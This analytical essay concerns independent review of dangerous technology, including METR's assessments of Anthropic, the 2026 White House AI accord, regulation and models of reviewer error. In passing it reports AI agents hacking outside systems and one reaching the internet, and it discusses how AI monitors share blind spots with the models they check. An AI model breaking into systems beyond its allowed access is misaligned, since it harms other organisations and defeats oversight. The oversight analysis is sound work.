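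METR, the non-profit evaluator that compiled the catalogue of agent incidents, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 through an ordinary programming interface. METR (2026) reports that the model was substantially better than its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but probably could not fully automate AI research. METR recorded these observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and did not examine the biology threshold. It worked without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. METR discloses these terms at the top of the page.

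### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR also did a much deeper review from 12 August to 29 October 2026, investigating whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Anthropic paid no fee but supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Even then, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

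METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate was a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

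Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible safety reason, but a company would want to keep the same facts from its competitors anyway. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether they affected important conclusions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

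METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The review also showed that Anthropic's public and private reports differed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested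 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it mattered because the early warning threshold apparently depended on a doubling. If a company has to act only once it is confident that the factor exceeds two, it can wait when the estimate is 1.97. An early warning is meant to leave time to prepare, so it makes more sense to require action unless the company is confident that the factor is below two. Under that rule, the company would have to act on an estimate of 1.97.

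The review had little visible effect on Anthropic's next release. Mythos 5.2 came out four days after METR published its findings. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as saying that this was the company's first release since then. Anthropic again decided that the threshold for automated research had not been crossed, and Mowshowitz, who had accepted its judgement on biology, objected. But Anthropic did not defy METR by releasing the model, because METR had not said that doing so would be dangerous. The review was mainly useful for showing outsiders how close the decision had been.

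### The White House accord

The American government has relied on voluntary promises. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers could give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the agencies have no authority to approve or block a release. By August the government had a detailed framework to discuss with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) reports that the framework allows up to 30 days of testing before release and that the threshold for including a model is classified. Officials may have good reason to hide from attackers which abilities worry them, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a developer should have submitted a model.

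On 29 September, after months of incidents involving AI agents, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business includes Elon Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. Under the accord, an internal team and an independent external auditor will both check that the monitoring works. They will report to an independent committee of the company's board, which is supposed to make sure that any problems are fixed.

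The board committee could be useful because it gives staff and auditors a way to raise concerns without going through executives. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that heard such warnings directly could at least demand an explanation.

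Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. His adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the White House task force that oversees it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

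- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will write its own standards, and the auditors will start work up to a month before these are due. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its standards, which would help to detect carelessness, but this would not detect complacency if the standards were too weak. For that, the auditor would need permission to criticise the standards, and someone outside the company would have to read the criticism. The published commitments do not require a company to release its auditor's findings.

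### The law in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places extra binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

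The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers provide the guaranteed access and the authority to act on a reviewer's findings that the American arrangements lack. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission may discover a danger only after people have started using the model.

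A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter promise to use independent external evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is realistic, but it means a model can go without outside review when expertise is scarcest. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

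American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Disclosure laws make it easier to catch a company breaking its own promises, although the fines are small for companies this large.

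### Anthropic's draft bill

A federal law could replace some of these state rules. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

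Licensing would let a regulator exclude incompetent evaluators and punish lax ones. Without it, a developer could look for the most lenient evaluator. The main argument against licensing is that few people can do this work, and a slow or badly designed scheme might shut out small groups like METR in favour of large auditing firms with less technical knowledge. Licensed evaluators would also still want to be hired again. Requiring evaluators to publish their methods, and letting a regulator bar those who did poor work, might deal with incompetence without closing the field to newcomers.

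The rule about blocking models is a more serious weakness. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 100 million people. That is 100,000 expected deaths, but few judges would call the disaster imminent. The government would also have to prove its case, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch faced a similar burden of proof.

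Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved. Officials who could block any model on their own authority might use that power against a company they disliked, and Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". A court could protect developers from that while applying a different test, such as whether the developer had shown the risk to be below an agreed limit. The company would then bear the burden of proof, and the judge would still be independent of both sides.

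### Checking a secret discovery

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported cryptographic weaknesses to the US government that they had found separately. Outsiders had to judge the danger, although almost nobody could examine it. Anthropic (2026) explains in the companies' joint statement that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they existed before anyone noticed them. The companies consulted officials on "what to disclose and when".

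The government's first warnings were confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and that on the same day the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true if the flaws are serious but will take time to exploit, but officials did not explain this. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled the markets before the companies issued their statement.

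Britain's cybersecurity agency then confirmed, after a briefing from the US, that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. It too saw no immediate threat.

By Goldman's test for agreement among experts, the British confirmation is good evidence that the weaknesses are real. A competent mathematician can check whether an attack works, and would probably have noticed if it did not. The agency also had no stake in the companies' success. The confirmation is weaker evidence that there is no immediate threat, because that depends on who else might find the same weaknesses, how soon they could use them and how fast everyone can change their software. The British agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans, so the two governments may have relied on much of the same information.

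Secrecy was easier to justify here than for METR's redactions, since publishing an attack could help criminals use it. The public also received advice it could follow without knowing the details. OpenAI and Anthropic said the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and are unaffected. The companies also brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) read the statement as strong reassurance that cryptography was not close to a general collapse.

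Reviewers could handle biological risks in a similar way. Developers have good reason not to publish test results that would help someone make a weapon, but two qualified groups could see them in confidence and publish separate verdicts. Each group would need to receive the evidence directly from the developer, because their agreement would be worth much less if the first group chose what the second one saw.

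### What limits the reviewers

Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors and will presumably pay them. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, much like the researchers with drug-company funding whom Goldman discussed. METR avoids fees, but it needs the developer's permission to return, and it might lose that permission if it writes a harsh report. Its public disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold is some evidence that it resisted this pressure. A better arrangement would have developers pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, who would have a legal right of access.

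Money is probably not the main constraint on how much reviewers can do. METR's deeper assessment took about 27.5 person-weeks (2.5 staff for 11 weeks) to answer one question at one company. The accord mentions alignment and the risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. To study those four subjects in the same depth at all six companies would take

4 × 6 × 27.5 = 660 person-weeks,

or about 14 years of work for one person. The companies could easily afford that. But some of the reviewers would have to understand both advanced AI and the making of biological weapons, and such people are hard to find, especially if they may not have worked for a developer.

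Reviewers are also short of time. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. METR's assessment lasted 78 days, and its verdict on Anthropic's July models came out in November, when the company had already released a newer model. Reviewers who start again with each model will always be late. They could keep up more easily if they stayed inside the company and studied its methods continuously, although after years of working alongside the staff they may come to share the staff's assumptions.

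Confidential evidence weakens even a good review, because the public cannot check the reviewers' verdict. Hardwig would recognise the problem, since readers of METR's report rely on METR instead of Anthropic and still cannot see the reasons. Relying on METR is an improvement if it is competent and has less to gain than Anthropic from a favourable answer. METR's right to disclose important redactions also helps, because readers know which conclusions they are taking on trust.

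These problems would matter less if reviewers' findings had consequences. Anthropic did not have to act on METR's doubts about the threshold, and an auditor under the accord can only report to a board committee that ultimately answers to the company's shareholders. But reviewers with a veto might block useful models to avoid blame, and developers might show them less. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR a private version of its risk report, and might have been less open with a body that could stop a release.

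A more modest rule would give reviewers a right to see the evidence and require the developer to answer serious objections in public before releasing a model. The developer would still decide whether to release it, but could not use a phrase like "not yet by a factor of 2" to conceal that a threshold is disputed.

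## When a record of carelessness justifies independent scrutiny

Few people can do this kind of reviewing, so governments have to choose which projects get it. A record of carelessness is one reason to choose a project. The choice should also depend on how bad a disaster could be and on how likely reviewers are to find a flaw and get it fixed.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who assessed the risk | Who would have borne it | Limit set beforehand | Could outsiders see the argument? | What outsiders found | What changed |
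|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere, 1942–46 | The bomb's own physicists | Everyone | Perhaps Compton's 3 in a million | No | Thin evidence, but no danger | A fuller argument and later measurements |
| Apollo quarantine, 1969 | NASA, with regulators | Everyone | No | Partly | Leaks in the last barrier | Repairs, but no delay |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biologists in the field | Laboratory staff and the public | No | Partly | No overlooked danger | A pause, then guidelines |
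| Reactors, 1975 | A team working for the regulator | The public | No | Yes, with difficulty | Error bars too small | Safety improvements after later accidents |
| Shuttle, before 1986 | NASA's managers | The crews | No | Only after Challenger | A risk about 1,000 times the managers' figure | Lower risk after each accident |
| RHIC collider, 1999 | Mostly physicists the laboratory chose | Everyone | No | Yes | Misread risk bounds | Wording and calculations |
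| Kansas laboratory, 2010–12 | The department building it | Mainly farmers | No | Yes | Inadequate risk assessments | A new assessment and design changes |
| Bird flu research, from 2011 | Virologists doing the work | The public | No | Yes | Unsupported assumptions | A funding pause, then a ban in 2026 |
| AI forecasts, from 2022 | Specialists and generalists | Everyone | No | Yes | Both groups had underestimated AI progress | Few opinions |
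| AI agents' break-ins, 2026 | The developers | Other organisations | No | Only afterwards | Incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed | More monitoring and disclosure |
| Anthropic's risk report, 2026 | Anthropic | Everyone | Yes, but Anthropic could change it | METR saw a private version | A threshold perhaps already crossed | Little in the next release |

In most of these cases, the people doing the work assessed its risks themselves or chose the people who did. Most of the people at risk had no say. The shuttle's crews were volunteers, but their managers' estimate of the danger was about a thousand times too low.

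Hardly anyone has set an acceptable limit in advance, and people who have named one disagree enormously. AI Impacts quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that he might accept a risk of extinction as high as 2% if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. A 2% risk amounts to about 160 million expected deaths and is more than a trillion times the yearly limit that Kent proposed for colliders.

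Outsiders found bad arguments, like those about RHIC, more often than they found hidden dangers. The shuttle was the clearest exception.

Criticism alone mostly led to changes in documents, while the work itself changed when Congress or a funding agency withheld money, when scientists chose to stop, or after an accident. Eleven cases are too few to prove that these were the causes. Self-assessment also did not always go wrong. The Los Alamos physicists were right that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, despite their secrecy and their stake in the project, and the biologists of 1974 were, if anything, too cautious.

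### How far one lapse should lower trust

Suppose that 10% of the teams doing some kind of dangerous work are careless. A certain lapse, such as missing a scheduled inspection, happens in 60% of careless teams and 10% of careful ones. Out of 100 teams, six of the ten careless ones will have had the lapse, and so will nine of the 90 careful ones. The chance that a team with the lapse is careless is therefore

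P(careless | lapse) = 6 ÷ (6 + 9) = 40%.

The lapse has quadrupled the chance that the team is careless, but the team is still more likely to be careful. An outsider who concluded that every team with one lapse was careless would be wrong about most of them.

Now suppose that the safety arguments of careless teams fail 5% of the time, and those of careful teams 0.1%. The chance of argument failure is

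- before the lapse: (0.1 × 0.05) + (0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.6%
- after the lapse: (0.4 × 0.05) + (0.6 × 0.001) ≈ 2.1%

A second, independent lapse of the same kind would raise the chance of carelessness to 80% and the chance that the argument fails to about 4%. Two lapses with a single cause, such as one badly trained technician, are only slightly stronger evidence of carelessness than one lapse.

The calculation assumes that teams careless about precautions also make worse safety arguments. That is reasonable when the same people do both. At Castle Bravo, the assumption would have misled an outsider, because the poor planning for fallout was no reason to doubt the physics of ignition.

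### Informative lapses and noise

How strongly a lapse suggests carelessness depends on how much more common it is among careless teams than careful ones. Apart from the example above, the figures in this table are invented, but they show how widely lapses can differ as evidence.

| Finding | Share of careless teams | Share of careful teams | Chance of carelessness afterwards | Chance of argument failure |
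|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed inspection | 40% | 90% | 5% | 0.3% |
| A torn glove | 90% | 75% | 12% | 0.7% |
| A missed inspection | 60% | 10% | 40% | 2.1% |
| A warning that staff ignored | 30% | 1% | 77% | 3.9% |

A torn glove is very weak evidence of carelessness, because gloves tear in good laboratories too. Ignoring a warning is stronger evidence, because careful teams hardly ever do it, though it is less common even among careless teams. The Beijing institute had such a warning when two students caught SARS in February 2004, and OpenAI had one when an agent reached the internet in May 2026. Hiding a failure is similarly strong evidence, and so is relaxing a standard after failing to meet it, as NASA did with its cracked turbine blades.

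A simple count of lapses can mislead. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major American airlines between 1990 and early 1996. Airlines with more non-fatal incidents had slightly lower passenger death rates. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents, but one would expect it to be positive if such events were a sign of danger. In an earlier period, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. Barnett and Wang conclude that engineers should learn from non-fatal events but that nobody should use them to measure an airline's current safety.

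The study's other results suggest that the incident counts may have failed because the airlines were about equally safe, leaving nothing for the counts to predict. The seven largest long-established airlines had at most 15 fatal accidents between them in ten years, and the differences in their death rates could easily have been luck. More conscientious airlines may also have reported more incidents. The study is a good reason not to rank well-regulated organisations by their number of lapses, but it is weak evidence about fields in which some teams are much worse than others.

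How a lapse comes to light also matters. Suppose careless teams disclose one in ten of their missed inspections, and careful teams disclose six in ten. Then 6% of careless teams disclose one (a tenth of the 60% that miss one), and so do 6% of careful teams (six-tenths of the 10% that miss one). A missed inspection that a team discloses is therefore no evidence of carelessness, whereas one that an inspector finds in a routine check still raises the chance that the team is careless to 40%. A regulator who treated the two alike would punish teams for being honest.

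What the team does next is often more revealing. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes research by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley on airlines' near misses, which would have turned out worse without good luck. A team shows some conscientiousness if it investigates a near miss and changes its procedures, but complacency if it takes its luck as proof of safety.

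### When scrutiny is worth its cost

Independent scrutiny is worth its cost when the expected harm it would avert is greater than that cost. The expected number of deaths averted is

P(¬A) × d × r × P(X|¬A) × N.

As before, P(¬A) is the chance that the argument fails, and P(X|¬A) is the chance of disaster if it does. The reviewers detect the flaw with probability d, and somebody then removes the danger with probability r. N is the number of people the disaster would kill.

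Suppose a project's worst accident would kill a million people and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening if the safety argument is wrong. Reviewers would find 70% of flaws, and the project's team would fix half of those. A review costs $5 million, including the cost of delay, and society is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death.

| | Chance of argument failure | Expected deaths averted | Value of the review |
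|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lapse | 0.59% | 0.21 | $2.1 million |
| After the lapse | 2.06% | 0.72 | $7.2 million |

The review becomes worthwhile only after the lapse, although the team is probably still careful.

The result changes if the project fixes only a tenth of the flaws that reviewers find, because the review is worth $1.4 million even after the lapse. Better reviewers would hardly help, and the money would be better spent on getting someone the authority to act.

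If the worst accident would kill 100 million people, an independent review is worth over $200 million even when the project has no record of carelessness, so the review shouldn't wait for a lapse. Such a record matters most for moderately dangerous projects and for deciding how thorough a review should be.

If N is large enough, even a far-fetched danger could seem to justify a review, so the earlier requirement of a plausible mechanism applies here too.

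### Reviewers who share blind spots

Adding a second reviewer seems an easy way to find more flaws. If two reviewers each miss 30% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%. If they always miss the same ones, the second adds nothing and the pair still misses 30%. In general, if each misses a share m, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

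If two specialists each miss 30% of flaws (m = 30%) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 19.5% of flaws. Replacing the second specialist with someone from another field who misses half of all flaws, but independently of the first, would lower that to 15%. A weaker reviewer can therefore be more useful than a second specialist with the same training.

Adding reviewers doesn't help catch a flaw that nobody in the field can see. Suppose that 20% of flaws are invisible to everyone, and that each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the rest. One reviewer would then miss 30% of all flaws, two would miss 21%, and a hundred would still miss 20%. Biologists once shared such a blind spot when they counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46, an error that Ord and colleagues say lasted more than 30 years.

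A miss rate of 30% may be optimistic. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers. On average, the reviewers found three or fewer of the nine. *The Peer Review Process* reports a 1998 experiment with eight planted errors, in which no reviewer found more than five. Journal reviewers work quickly, and specialists with several months and access to the data should do better. But if each reviewer misses two-thirds of flaws, it takes three fully independent reviewers to bring the share of flaws that all of them miss down to 30%.

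Engineers have asked separate teams to write the same program, hoping that the versions would not fail together. In one experiment, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile defence program, and researchers ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of those cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. Some programmers had separately made the same mistakes in geometry. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that engineers cannot simply assume that versions fail independently when lives depend on the software.

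AI models share mistakes too, which matters because developers now routinely use one model to check another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models would sometimes pick the same wrong answer by chance, since a multiple-choice question has only a few, but chance would not make the vote do so badly.

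Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. It raises the concern that people will rely more on AI reviewers as flaws become harder for humans to see, while those reviewers become less independent of the models they check.

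A test in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) can expose some shared mistakes without anyone knowing the right answers. Researchers show two models a claim and its logical opposite, one at a time. Exactly one of the statements is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one. If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake.

Ord and colleagues recommend making human reviewers less alike by splitting them into two teams. A "blue" team tries to assess the risk objectively, while a "red" team of devil's advocates tries to show that the danger is real. The teams then criticise each other's work and revise their estimates, repeating the process several times. The red team is biased too, but in the opposite direction from the bias insiders are likely to have. Its members can also take pride in finding a flaw, as the shuttle's software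 testers did.

Ord and colleagues think such methods, together with independent replication, could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. Alone, a red team that finds 70% of flaws would only lower a one in 1,000 chance that an argument fails to three in 10,000. Lowering it to one in 100,000 would take four such teams with independent blind spots. Red teams are therefore probably more useful for exposing particular flaws than for justifying a very small probability.

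### The case for deferring to experts

Most outsiders who disagree with specialists are wrong. Epistemic modesty is the view that people should move their beliefs towards those of others who are at least as well informed. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) supports this view by citing Robert Aumann's theorem that two perfectly rational people who begin with the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. Real people rarely meet these conditions, but someone without training who thinks a physicist has made an elementary mistake should usually suspect their own reasoning first.

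This argument is a stronger guide to what outsiders should believe than to whether they should ask for a check. In the worked example, a review is still worth commissioning even though an outsider can be almost 98% confident that the team's argument is sound. Modesty also applies to the specialists, so a team that knows how often experts are overconfident has a reason to welcome a second opinion.

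False alarms are a more practical objection. According to Prologue Magazine, most scientists dismissed Carl Sagan's warning about lunar microbes, but no politician was willing to be seen taking even a remote risk. NASA then paid for a quarantine that proved unnecessary.

The rule for scrutiny can take account of this. Suppose reviewers wrongly object to 5% of sound arguments, and each false alarm causes $50 million of delay. That adds about $2.4 million to the expected cost of every review. The review in the example now costs $7.4 million and is worth $7.2 million, so it is no longer quite justified. Delay can also lead to deaths. If a vaccine would save 1,000 people a year, a six-month delay would result in 500 deaths, far more than the fraction of a death that the review would prevent on average. A review that runs alongside the work avoids much of this delay, as long as it finishes before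 the dangerous step.

Those who favour deference can also object that famous cases are a biased sample. Suppose that ten of 1,000 safety arguments fail badly, and that all ten become famous along with ten sound ones. Half of the famous cases are then failures, although the true failure rate is 1%. The table of cases therefore can't show how often experts fail. But some lapses and failures can also be missing from the record. A lapse that did no harm may never become public, and a failure that killed everyone would leave nobody to study it.

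Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether the world's elites would "navigate the creation of AI just fine". His answer in *Elites and AI* was "probably not". Leaders have often failed to act on clear warnings, and he thought AI might not give any before it became very dangerous. The hopeful argument was that AI would give visible warnings, and that leaders act when they are warned, as they did about asteroids. He wanted more research on the question.

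The break-ins of 2026 partly tested the hopeful argument. They were visible warnings, and companies and governments responded within months, so the argument was right about that much. But the American government settled for voluntary promises, and no one yet knows how leaders would respond to a warning that required them to give up something valuable.

### When any one of several teams can go ahead

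Even if most teams are careful, the public may be exposed to the judgement of the least careful one. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Several teams could each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. Each team wants what is best for the world and goes ahead if it thinks the benefits outweigh the harms. The step happens unless every team holds back, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic team.

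If the step is in fact harmful, let p be the chance that one team mistakenly judges it beneficial. With N teams making independent errors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the true value of the step is −1 and the teams' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each team then has a 16% chance of wrongly estimating that the value is positive. Even if no team is selfish or biased, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four teams and 97% with 20.

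Some astronomers, for example, have tried to contact aliens by radio, which critics fear could attract hostile ones. AI Impacts reports that in 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that a body representing humankind should decide whether to send such messages. The principle was never adopted, and astronomers sent another message as recently as 2017.

Teams can avoid the curse by sharing their evidence or voting by majority. They could even let the tallest person decide, since that person's errors are no more likely to be optimistic than pessimistic. If the teams cannot communicate, each can demand a larger expected benefit before acting, in case it is the most optimistic.

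*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that ideally rational teams would do this anyway, because a team's decision matters only if every other team has held back, which is evidence that the step is a bad idea. If 15 teams had impressions that were right 75% of the time and each followed its own, a harmful paper would appear 99% of the time. If all reasoned strategically, a team with a favourable impression would publish only about 15% of the time, and the harmful paper would appear about 43% of the time. If the teams instead talked to each other and took a majority vote, they would approve it less than 2% of the time.

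Real people fall somewhere in between. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments whose participants included elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. People usually acted too readily on their own information. They were more cautious when they knew the stakes were high and only a few people could act, apparently because they did not want sole responsibility for a disaster. This is mildly encouraging for frontier AI, which only a few companies can develop, although competition between them may weaken the effect.

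The curse also works in reverse when any one of several reviewers can block a project, because the most pessimistic reviewer then decides. Five reviewers who each independently object to 5% of sound projects would together block about 23% of them, far more than if the panel voted.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that much of human progress came from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and call this embarrassing. But if Galileo had been wrong about the planets, other astronomers could have corrected him, whereas nobody could correct a team's mistaken release of a virus in the same way. The case for restraint is therefore much stronger for irreversible physical risks than for unpopular ideas.

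Reviewing one careless team can reduce risk more than reviewing several ordinary ones. Suppose five ordinary teams each have a 0.6% chance of argument failure, and a sixth, careless team has a 5% chance. If reviewers catch 70% of flaws and the teams fix them, reviewing all five ordinary teams lowers the combined chance of failure by about 2 percentage points, while reviewing only the careless team lowers it by 3.5. If review is voluntary, the careless team may also be the least likely to request it.
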